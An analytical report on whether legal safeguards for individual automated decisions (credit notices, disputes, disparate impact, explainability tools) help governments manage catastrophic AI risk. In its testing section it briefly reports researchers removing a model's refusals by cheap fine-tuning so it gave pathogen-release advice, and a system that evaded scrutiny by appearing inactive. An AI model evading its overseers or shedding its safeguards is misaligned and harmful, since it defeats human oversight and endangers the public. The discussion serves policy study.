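# Do safeguards for individual automated decisions help to govern catastrophic AI risk?

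## The safeguards, the larger risks and the question

Individual-decision safeguards are legal duties on lenders, employers and other organisations that use automated systems to make decisions about people. The organisation must explain a decision, let the person challenge it, and avoid unjustified disparities between groups. The American versions come from civil rights and consumer credit statutes of the 1960s and 1970s, and the European ones come mainly from data protection law. Scholars and advocates have more recently argued over whether these duties also help governments handle much larger dangers from AI, up to mass casualties and loss of human control. Some hold that a state learns to govern AI by governing credit scores and hiring tools first. Others hold that the two problems have little in common, and that work on credit and hiring takes political attention that the larger dangers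 need.

### What a refused applicant receives

Suppose a woman in the United States asks her bank for a loan to repair her roof. The bank runs her application through a scoring model and turns her down because her score is below the cut-off.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles her to reasons. A US lender that refuses credit or offers worse terms must give the applicant an adverse action notice. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (Ammermann, 2013) explains that the bank has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify her, and that it must either state its specific reasons or tell her how to obtain them. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule that implements the Act, the reasons must be the principal ones and must match the factors the system actually scored. If the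 age of her car was a principal reason for the refusal, the bank has to list it, even if it looks odd. But the bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she has not lived at her address long enough.

Her right to contest comes from a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Contestation is any way a person can get a decision, or the data behind it, corrected or reviewed, and the FCRA lets her contest the data. Ammermann notes that if the bank relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. Under the dispute procedure in *15 USC 1681i*, OpenJurist's copy of the statute, the agency must then reinvestigate free of charge and, within 30 days, record the current status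 of the item or delete it. None of this requires the bank to reconsider her application. She can correct the file and reapply, but if the file was accurate and the model weighed it badly, the FCRA gives her little help.

EU law gives an applicant rights over the decision itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are wide. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and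 contest the decision.

The GDPR also requires an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that means in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the customer must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. At least in principle, such an explanation would tell her more than "length of residence" tells the American applicant.

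Protection against group disparity concerns everyone who applied, rather than a single applicant. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. Suppose the bank's model gives weight to length of residence, and the women who applied have moved house more often than the men. The model turns down more women, even though sex is not an input. Under a disparate-impact rule, the bank would have to show that the factor meets a legitimate business need. It could still lose if there were a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model or practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. The applicant could hardly discover any of this from her own notice, because the evidence is in the bank's records of other people.

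This rule comes mainly from an employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in job cases from 1971, and regulators extended it to credit in 1977. Whether the woman with the leaking roof can still use the doctrine depends on what she wanted the money for. In 2026 the CFPB removed the test from its rule and declared that ECOA does not recognise such liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, notes that the Fair Housing Act still supports disparate-impact claims over loans to buy, improve or maintain a home. For a car loan, she would need a state law that allows such claims or a court willing to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

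### Measuring a disparity

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If an employer puts 100 men and 100 women through a screening tool, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

That figure is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, generally treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above it (EEOC, 2024). The wording doesn't cover a ratio of exactly 0.8. If 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which the EEOC would generally have treated as evidence of adverse impact for the employer to explain.

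It is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In the example, with 100 people in each group, a standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the p-value falls far below 0.001.

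A ratio below the line is not conclusive either. Under the EEOC guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure by validating it, which means producing evidence that it relates to job performance. The employer should also look for alternatives with less adverse impact as part of validation. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive portions of the guidelines. The use of impact ratios has spread beyond the guidelines, and bias audits, which test how a decision tool's results differ between groups, usually report them.

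### Frontier models and systemic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security, such as the ability to design chemical weapons, exploit flaws in safety-critical software or evade human control. The first definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a given model is dangerous, which a regulator has to find out. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control.

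"Systemic risk" is a more confusing term because two bodies of law define it differently. In the EU's AI Act, it is a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes harm to fundamental rights. A single model that discriminated against job applicants across thousands of employers might qualify without endangering anyone's life. In financial regulation, systemic risk is the danger that a disruption of the financial system will seriously damage the wider economy. This danger often comes from the connections between institutions, since banks that each look sound can bring one another down if they have lent to each other or hold the same assets.

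Anderljung and colleagues start from three difficulties and derive from them what it would take to govern catastrophic AI risk.

Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users sometimes draw out further abilities after release. Somebody therefore has to test for dangerous capabilities before release, with outside experts checking the work, and repeat the assessment when new information arrives. A model can also cause harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, and people find ways around built-in refusals, so regulators need to know what goes wrong in use. The proposal mentions disclosure, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report serious incidents is the obvious way to put part of this into practice. Finally, developers need strong security against theft, because a frontier model costs far more to train than to run and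 a thief avoids the training cost.

All of this achieves little unless someone can act on a bad result. The options in the proposal range from unrestricted release to no release until the developer has reduced the risk. The proposal expresses doubt that self-regulation will be enough, and discusses giving a public authority power to sanction developers or license models. A regulator that can read a test report but cannot stop a release has to rely on the developer to act voluntarily.

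The proposal sketches a regime but offers no evidence that one would work. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft helped to write the underlying white paper, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves call suspicion of industry bias healthy. Still, the proposal is a fair starting point as a list of tasks, and it shows how much regulatory capacity the job needs. Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, legal powers, information and methods that let a public body make rules work. A credit examiner who checks whether a bank's notices list the true reasons has one sort of capacity. It is disputed whether any of that capacity would help someone who has to judge a test for chemical weapons knowledge.

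### Two claims

The transfer claim is that building safeguards for individual automated decisions first improves a government's capacity to govern catastrophic AI risk. This is hard to refute as stated, because almost any experience teaches a government something. A testable version would make two predictions. Agencies that ran the older safeguards should later supply frontier AI regulation with identifiable staff, powers, test methods or reporting channels, and governments with that experience should regulate frontier AI better than comparable governments without it. If frontier regulators take their people and methods from elsewhere, such as cybersecurity or weapons control, and the experienced governments do no better, the claim is false.

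Two kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. A frontier law may borrow a phrase or a form from a hiring law, which shows that the drafters had read the hiring law but not that anyone can now carry out the task it requires. And a government that regulates credit models strictly may also regulate frontier models strictly simply because its voters and legislators favour regulation. The two would then be correlated even if nothing carried over from credit regulation to frontier regulation.

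The diversion claim is that work on one of the two kinds of risk takes attention or resources from the other. Some people who work on discrimination say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, and some who work on catastrophe say that bias rules use up political support that frontier laws need. If the claim is true, then when one agenda gains something countable, such as committee hours, agency budgets, research grants or press coverage, the other should end up with less of it than it otherwise would have. The claim is false if gains for one agenda have no effect on the other or help it. Rising totals for both do not settle the question, because interest in AI as a whole may have grown fast enough to hide a real loss.

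Transfer and diversion can both happen. An agency might train twenty auditors on hiring tools and later move them to frontier testing, while the legislature that created the agency spends its only AI bill of the session on hiring. It is equally possible that neither happens, if the two fields have separate experts, budgets and committees.

### Three questions that people run together

The safeguards work on their own terms if they give a refused applicant reasons she can use, correct errors when she disputes them, and reduce disparities that nothing justifies. Whether they do this bears less directly than one might expect on whether they also help to govern catastrophic AI risk. An agency may learn nothing about frontier models from a safeguard that works well, but it may learn from a failed safeguard why it failed.

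Does anything built for these safeguards also help to govern catastrophic AI risk? This is the transfer claim without the word "first", and it can be partly true. For example, powers to demand records might carry over while testing methods do not.

Doing the safeguards first is better than doing both at once only if the later frontier rules reduce risk enough to make up for the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that frontier rules adopted today would remove 20% of the catastrophic risk in each of the next ten years, and that a government could write better ones after three years spent on safeguards. Seven years of the better rules must then remove more risk than ten years of the weaker ones, so they have to remove more than 10 × 20% / 7, or about 29%, of each year's risk. That assumes an equal risk each year. If most of the danger lies in the later years, waiting does less harm, and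 if it lies in the next three, waiting may lose nearly all the reduction in risk.

Introducing the safeguards before frontier rules is better only if working on both at once would make one of the two jobs worse, for instance because there are too few qualified staff. Otherwise, a government can begin on frontier rules now and improve them as it learns from credit and hiring. The case for "safeguards first" therefore needs evidence that staff or other resources are scarce, as well as evidence that the lessons transfer. The diversion claim also relies on scarcity.

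If the safeguards don't help to govern catastrophic AI risk, we lose one argument for them, but they may still be justified. According to NCLC, Congress passed ECOA to remedy widespread credit discrimination against women, long before anyone proposed rules for frontier models. A woman who is denied a loan because of an error in her credit file has good reason to want it corrected.

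## The arguments for and against transfer

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that governments should regulate both the present harms of AI and more dangerous systems, and that rules on the first will make it easier to regulate the second. One of their several reasons is that a legislature can amend an existing AI statute when a new danger appears, which is easier than writing a law from scratch.

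Arbel, Tokson and Lin also argue that some tools serve both purposes. A law against discriminatory models might require the government to screen models before release, and the screeners could also catch dangerous ones. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, can show that a model produces toxic text, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Their longer law review article, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a licensing regime under which a firm might have to justify a new system on grounds including safety, accuracy and non-discrimination. One office could then review both kinds of risk in a single application.

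Private lawsuits serve in the scheme as an early warning system. Suing over a harmful system brings it to public notice faster than lobbying for a new law, and courts can usually respond long before legislatures do. Arbel and colleagues add that the prospect of liability may push developers to test their systems more and learn more about how they work.

The remaining argument is political. Arbel and colleagues expect a political culture that recognises one AI risk to recognise others more readily. They compare this with climate change, where people who accept the long-term risk also tend to accept present harms such as extreme weather, and they cite survey research in which experience of the immediate effects predicted a change of opinion about climate change overall. The comparison is suggestive, but floods and long-run warming have the same cause. A biased hiring tool and a model that helps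 someone make a pathogen do harm in quite different ways, even if they share some technology, so learning to worry about the hiring tool teaches a voter little about the risk from pathogens.

This is not enough to support the transfer claim, because pre-release screening, red teaming and licensing are not safeguards for individual decisions. A notice or a right to human review applies only after a system has made a decision about someone. Arbel and colleagues make a similar distinction themselves. They use "systemic" regulation to mean regulating the technology from research onwards, as opposed to regulating particular applications. (This third sense of the word describes the rule, not the risk.) An IBM representative told Congress to regulate only applications, such as credit decisions and job screening, and Arbel and colleagues called that approach myopic.

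They also do not argue that either kind of risk should be addressed first. They think fear of catastrophe can bring AI regulation money, momentum and the support of legislators who care little about discrimination, so attention to the larger risks can help address the smaller ones as well. This is an argument for working on both at once, and it offers very little support for "safeguards first".

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split between near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They advise people who worry about the long term to pay attention to current issues, because the policies and collaborations that take shape now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on privacy or bias could in turn use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. However, an early rule that fits frontier models badly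 may also last.

In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas propose borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. A duty to admit outside auditors could be such a rule. Similarly, a hospital can list frequent small losses and rare large ones on the same risk register without first deciding which matters more. But agreeing that both belong on the register doesn't show that work on one prepares anyone for the other.

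### Five channels

If work on credit and hiring helps with frontier models, it must pass on something specific. The candidates are legal powers, staff, audit methods, information duties and political coalitions, and each would leave traces in existing frontier laws and agencies. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, supply much of the material for such a list. They looked for policies that the two camps they call "doomers" and "ethicists" could each support for their own reasons.

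Legal powers are the easiest safeguards to check for transfer, because they are written down. An agency that can demand a lender's records or order it to stop a practice might use the same power on a frontier developer. We would need to know whether the statute covers developers and whether the agency can act before anyone is harmed. Notice duties are weak on the second point, because the authority to penalise a bank for a defective notice does not let a regulator stop a developer from releasing a model.

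If staff moved from regulating automated decisions to regulating frontier AI, their names and job titles would show it. Arnold and Toner report that even the lead agencies carrying out the October 2023 executive order on AI were typically short of money and of people who understood the technology. They recommend higher public salaries and faster hiring, which would help any AI regulator. Some skills should be useful in both kinds of regulation, such as reading technical documentation or noticing that a firm has chosen a flattering test. But a frontier regulator also needs security engineers and biologists, and a credit regulator has little reason to employ biologists.

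The case for transferring audit methods is more mixed. Arnold and Toner call current techniques for measuring AI risk rudimentary, and they criticize red teamers for testing systems ad hoc without producing metrics that others can reproduce. This weakens the claim that red teaming helps govern both individual automated decisions and catastrophic risk. A single session may well reveal both toxic text and dangerous knowledge, but if nobody can repeat it, regulators have little to carry over from one area to the other.

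The institutions around an audit may carry over better than the tests. Rules on who pays the auditor and what the auditor may see can stay much the same whether the audit concerns selection rates or chemical weapons. Arnold and Toner suggest that the US government require third-party certification for at least some of the AI systems it buys. They also suggest an AI counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies.

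Information duties differ in who receives the information. An adverse action notice informs one person of one decision. Arnold and Toner want developers to disclose training data, internal test results and risk management practices, and want a public system for tracking incidents, backed by powers to investigate. An examiner who has checked whether lenders state their true reasons has at least practised comparing a firm's account with its records. But a notice only works if it reaches the applicant, whereas Arbel and colleagues consider some details of model architecture and training too sensitive for public court filings. A frontier law would need a confidential way to disclose such details, and the notice rules offer no model for one.

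Coalitions would be visible in who sponsors bills and who testifies for them. Arnold and Toner argue that feuding between the camps leaves technology lobbyists with less opposition. But their description of the camps also shows why an alliance is difficult. One camp stresses labour and racial harms, which also concern the American left, while many in the other are closer to techno-libertarians or national security hawks. A coalition formed over hiring bias might therefore lack the legislators that a frontier AI bill needs. Still, the camps overlap in places. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works on current and near-future problems, says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously and that highly capable models already need urgent governance.

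### Rules built for other problems

Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) starts from the opposite worry, that rules aimed at immediate harm to individuals will miss rare and very large harms. It reviews American and European proposals up to 2023 and finds gaps in how they address general-purpose systems, misuse as models spread, and damage to social and political institutions.

Some safeguards are worded to protect individuals. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights phrases all five of its principles as protections for "you". Canada's draft AI law defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, which hardly covers damage to an election. Kolt regards individual protections as necessary but not sufficient.

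In one of Kolt's examples, researchers adapted a machine learning model built for drug discovery, and in six hours it generated designs for 40,000 chemical warfare agents. Notices, appeals and impact ratios would have been irrelevant, because nobody had applied for anything or been refused. The drafts of the EU's AI Act that Kolt examined entirely exempted systems developed for scientific research.

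Kolt also doubts that human oversight, which both the Blueprint and the AI Act rely on, can keep up with fast, large-scale systems, and considers the staff it would need too expensive. Kolt would rather governments invest in automated auditing of automated decisions. If they did, frontier regulators would have little to learn from human review of decisions such as loan refusals.

The first draft of the AI Act did not mention general-purpose systems. After heavy criticism, later drafts did, but they imposed duties only on general-purpose systems that someone might put to a high-risk use, and a provider could avoid those duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. The drafters had managed to extend the text, much as Tokson and colleagues would expect, but the new rules still depended on a system's use and not its capability. The final Act treats the most capable general-purpose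 models as a separate category. Having a text to amend may have saved the drafters some work, but they still had to design the rules for these models, the part of the Act that matters most for catastrophic risk.

A related objection concerns impact assessments, in which a firm describes an AI system's purpose and possible harms before using it. Dean Ball wrote *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* shortly after the 2024 US election, when Colorado had passed a law requiring such assessments and several other states were considering one. Ball grants that the idea is plausible for a bank that trains a small model on its past loans. The bank knows what the model is for, its data probably reflect past discrimination, and the project is already expensive enough that some extra paperwork adds little to the cost.

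Ball then imagines a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices. Within a minute, the model has automated the paperwork, built a pricing model that it predicts will raise revenue by 11–14%, and proposed changes to how the practice runs. Those changes could affect what patients in protected groups pay, so the dentist probably has to write an assessment, starting with the system's purpose and intended uses. The dentist doesn't know these yet and would naturally learn them by trying the model out in the practice, but the law requires the assessment first.

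One reader commented on the essay that a dentist who reorganises a business around a system without understanding it is behaving irresponsibly, and that having no required checks at all also seems bad. The pricing model in the story is also a narrow tool with one kind of output, so the dentist could assess it much as the bank assesses its loan model. The objection is therefore strong against assessing a general-purpose model by its intended uses, but weaker against assessing whatever a business ends up deploying.

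Ball is mainly concerned with the burden on businesses and says little about catastrophe, but the point about intended uses matters more for catastrophic risk. Anderljung and colleagues worry about abilities that the developer did not foresee, and a form that begins with the intended use is a poor way to find them. Ball would exempt generative foundation models from these laws completely. If legislatures agree, the agencies that enforce the laws will gain no experience with frontier developers, and less will transfer through the staff and powers channels.

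### Where the two problems differ

Individual-decision safeguards rely on four features of credit and hiring decisions that catastrophic AI risk mostly lacks.

| Feature | A refused loan or job application | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable claimant | The applicant, who knows about the refusal | Before the event, nobody in particular |
| Repeated events | Thousands of similar decisions | Very few or none, though near misses may recur |
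| Remedy after the fact | A corrected file, a new decision or damages | Little that could make good the loss |
| Measurable outcome | Selection rates and error rates | No agreed measure, so testers use substitutes |

Notices and dispute procedures help to expose errors because applicants have a reason to complain. No one has the same reason to complain about a model that might one day help to cause a pandemic. But victims of disparate impact often cannot see it, and regulators who look for group disparities already work without waiting for an informed complaint. In this respect, their experience is closer to the problem of governing frontier models than that of officials who handle disputes over credit files.

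Even when catastrophes are rare, regulators may be able to learn about them from near misses. Arbel and colleagues recount an accident at OpenAI in which a coding error reversed the sign of the reward during a training run. The model learned to produce the kind of text that human raters had marked lowest, and the researchers, who were asleep, noticed only when the training had finished. No applicant or customer could have complained, but a regulator would have learned of the accident if OpenAI had been required to report it. Near misses can replace the evidence that a bank's repeated decisions provide, but only if they have the same causes as the disasters they are supposed to predict, and nobody can be sure that they do.

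Kolt's argument about remedies is hard to answer. Kolt imagines attackers exploiting a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation infrastructure, causing losses on the scale of 9/11 or worse and leading to war. Compensation could not undo that. Liability might still deter a developer in advance, as Arbel and colleagues hope, but only up to what the developer can pay. If a hypothetical firm worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage, the most it could lose in a lawsuit is a tenth of that damage. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may be too small to deter and that harms are often hard to trace, so they want approval before deployment.

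These features correspond only loosely to how soon a harm occurs. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the distinction between near-term and long-term research is a poor guide to how priorities differ. Some harms also fit neither column of the table. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how algorithmic bias, technological unemployment and the concentration of power in AI companies could together entrench discrimination and lock in extreme global inequality.

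This partly answers Kolt. When harm builds up through millions of ordinary decisions, there are people who can bring claims and events that recur, and safeguards on those decisions might slow the harm. But they would do nothing about an engineered pathogen, and extreme inequality counts as catastrophic here only if it involves something like very large economic damage.

The last row of the table, on measurement, has become more of a problem as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. To study open-ended tasks, they had frontier agents attempt AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A computer can count how many applicants a hiring tool advanced, but judging a research paper takes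 an expert's time, so running many trials is expensive.

### What a clean test can establish

Even when trials are easy to run, rare failures are much harder to measure than disparities. The screening tool in the earlier example advanced 50% of men and 40% of women. With 200 people in each group, the standard test gives a p-value of about 0.04. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 390 people in each group. For a gap of 50% against 30%, 93 in each group is enough. Many large employers can supply that much data from a single hiring round.

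Suppose that a tester tests a frontier model n times for some dangerous failure and sees none. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this probability smaller than 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

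With 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 1 in 333, so the tester cannot exclude a failure rate of 1 in 500. About one in seven models with that rate would get through all 1,000 trials without a failure (0.998^1,000 is about 0.135). It takes about 1,500 clean trials to exclude a rate of 1 in 500 and about three million to exclude one in a million. Even one in a million may be too high. If people make ten million comparable requests a day (again an invented figure), that rate produces ten failures a day.

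The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Neither assumption is safe when the concern is catastrophe. A system may refuse a thousand rewordings of one question for the same reason, in which case they count as closer to one trial than a thousand. Malicious users also choose their inputs, so they will look for the cases that the tester left out.

They can also change the model. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment by MIT researchers in which participants asked a Meta model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, and the altered version gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues point out that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But however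 many tests the original model had passed, the results would not have shown how the altered one behaved.

Testing can change a system's behaviour. Tokson and colleagues mention a system that learned to escape a researcher's scrutiny by appearing inactive. No one can run trials of the catastrophe itself, so testers count something else, such as hazardous answers. The 3/n bound applies only to what they count, and they still have to guess how often a hazardous answer would lead to deaths.

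A tester can avoid part of the problem by checking whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all. One success in a thousand attempts shows that it can, and if the model lacks the ability, its failure rate in use matters much less. But it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. Kolt notes that we observe only the capabilities we test for, and others can go undetected.

Kolt suggests that a government could reward people who find flaws in high-risk systems, and plant some flaws to see how many they catch. If they catch nine of ten planted flaws and find no others, that is stronger evidence that the system has no others than if they had caught only two. This measures the quality of the search, which a count of clean trials does not, but it works only for flaws that resemble the planted ones.

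Narrow tools have a milder version of the same problem. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in validation and badly in hospitals. Even if the impact ratio can't transfer to frontier AI, an agency that has seen this happen with a medical or hiring tool has good reason to distrust a frontier developer's choice of test cases.

The statistical problem therefore weakens the audit-methods channel much more than the others. A power to demand records is equally useful for selection rates and for the results of a weapons test, and an experienced investigator can ask a developer how many tests it ran but did not report.

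### Institutions and resilience

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that governments control catastrophic risk by finding dangerous models and holding them back. Kapoor and colleagues put less weight on this, because they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a portfolio of defences that goes beyond aligning models and limiting their spread, with resilience, currently the most neglected defence, becoming central. For example, a resilient hospital could keep treating patients after an AI-assisted cyberattack, regardless of who built the model or which tests it had passed.

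On this view, transfer depends more on whether ordinary regulators can deal with AI in the fields they already know than on whether a credit examiner could judge a chemical weapons test. Experience with automated lending should help a financial regulator deal with AI in finance, so resilience may be the most promising place to look for transfer. But the help would stay within each field, and a bank regulator's competence does little to protect a water system.

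Kapoor and colleagues think that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they criticise people who treat existing organisations and procedures as fixed and insist that technology adapt to them. A government that took this advice would revise its credit and hiring safeguards while learning from them. The essay announces a new research organisation and sets out an agenda, so it does not yet offer evidence that resilience would reduce catastrophic risk or that regulators could build enough of it in time.

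Kolt also recommends a portfolio of strategies that fail independently of one another, which counts against transfer even where transfer works. On this view, governments should spread the work across several regulators, because a single regulator tends to prefer uniformity and to share the goals of the incumbent firms. A frontier regulator that took its staff, auditors and methods from the agencies that police hiring tools would start work sooner, but it would probably inherit their blind spots. If those agencies had learned to look only for harms that appear in a table of selection rates, the new one might miss other harms.

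## Experiments on explanations and human review

The laws behind safeguards for individual decisions are based on the assumptions that a lender can find out why its model refused someone, that the applicant can use the answer, and that a human reviewer will notice when the model is wrong. If these assumptions hold, agencies that enforce the safeguards may learn to tell true explanations from those that are only plausible, which would be valuable to a regulator of frontier AI. Controlled studies support the first assumption fairly well, with conditions, but support the other two much less.

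### How software picks out reasons

A traditional scorecard adds up points, so a lender can see from the points why an applicant was refused. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, or "features", in ways that nobody can follow. Lenders therefore use separate software to estimate how much each feature contributed to a given prediction, which is called feature attribution.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. The model predicts 6% for an average applicant and 14% for the woman with the leaking roof, who differs in having a high credit card balance and having moved to her address recently. If we change only the average applicant's card balance to match hers, the prediction rises to 9%. If we change only the time at the address, it rises to 7%, and if we change both, it rises to 14%.

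How much each factor contributed depends on the order in which they are added. If the balance comes first, it adds 3 percentage points and the residence then adds 5. If the residence comes first, it adds 1 point and the balance then adds 7. SHAP, a common attribution method, averages over the possible orders. This gives the balance (3 + 7)/2 = 5 points and the residence (1 + 5)/2 = 3, which add up to the full 8-point difference. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method in game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so for real credit models the software has to approximate the averages.

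LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of her application and runs them through the model. It fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP and LIME can disagree even if neither miscalculates. If her card balance is so high that a small reduction would not change her score, LIME may give the balance an attribution near zero, while SHAP gives it a large one because it compares her with the average applicant.

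### Tests on credit models

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school tested how well tools for explaining a model's decisions perform. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) studied 3,000 credit card applicants whom a machine-learning model would have rejected at a 10% threshold. Five technology companies used their own tools to name the four main drivers of each rejection, and the researchers added four open-source tools. The models being explained ranged from a simple logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

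No one knew the true reasons for the rejections, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. For each rejected applicant, they looked for someone else in the data who closely matched on the four named drivers. If the model would have accepted this neighbour, something other than the four drivers must have mattered. The complex models accepted only 4% of the neighbours when the tool used SHAP to rank inputs by how far they raised the predicted risk. They accepted 28% when the tool used LIME, which was hardly better than the 33% for four inputs chosen at random.

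Some SHAP-based tools did markedly worse on the complex models because they ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. Such a ranking can list a factor that helped an applicant among the reasons for refusing her.

In the second test, the researchers changed the four drivers in the applicant's favour and ran the model again. With the best tool, only 15% of the rejected applicants crossed the threshold on the complex models, compared with 2% when the researchers changed four random inputs. Many applicants started far from the threshold, and four inputs out of hundreds have little effect on their own, so an accurate notice can still be of little use to the person who receives it.

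The companies also tried to find each applicant a realistic path to approval within a year, which current law does not require. Blattner and colleagues asked for about four changes per person but allowed more.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Proposed changes beyond any seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
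| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted decision trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

Some of the advice behind these averages was absurd. One tool would have got 98% of applicants past the boosted-trees model, but it proposed 235 changes for each of them. Another would have got every applicant past the logistic regression with only four changes, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had observed over twelve months. Two companies usually proposed changing entirely different inputs for the same person.

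Blattner and colleagues also tested whether attribution helps a lender reduce disparities between groups. Some tools identified inputs associated with a large part of the disparity. But when the researchers dropped the few inputs the companies recommended removing, fairness did not improve significantly and the models predicted default much less well. Automated searches that built fairness into the model's training did better, and produced a range of models that balanced fairness and accuracy differently. An examiner looking for a less discriminatory alternative should therefore ask what other models the lender tried, as well as which inputs caused the disparity.

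These results are for tools and models from 2023 or earlier, and the models had not been refined as a lender's own would be. The data provider also concealed the names of some inputs, so nobody could translate the drivers into the reason codes that applicants see. The study shows that good tools can find inputs that distinguish rejected applicants from accepted ones, but it could not establish that those inputs caused the rejections.

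### Methods that disagree

When two tools produce different reasons for the same refusal, a bank has to choose which to print. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 said they often met such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

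Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several kinds of model, using data that included 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each and 4,937 American criminal defendants with seven. Their simplest measure is feature agreement, the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

The stricter measures also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, the same direction of effect, or both. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, and they disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

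Feature agreement, the simplest measure, has to be compared with chance. Two methods that each picked five of the defendants' seven inputs at random would share 3.6 of them on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 on those data is about what chance would produce. The FinRegLab figures look low but are further above chance. On the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP tools shared 1.8 of their four drivers and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3, whereas two random lists of four from, say, 300 inputs would share about 0.05.

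Some of the remaining disagreement is harmless. One tool may attribute a decision to a payment that was 30 days late and another to a payment that was 60 days late, but a notice would probably describe both as late payments. Blattner and colleagues found that agreement rose when they grouped related inputs, although some of that rise occurred because tools are more likely to agree by chance when there are fewer categories.

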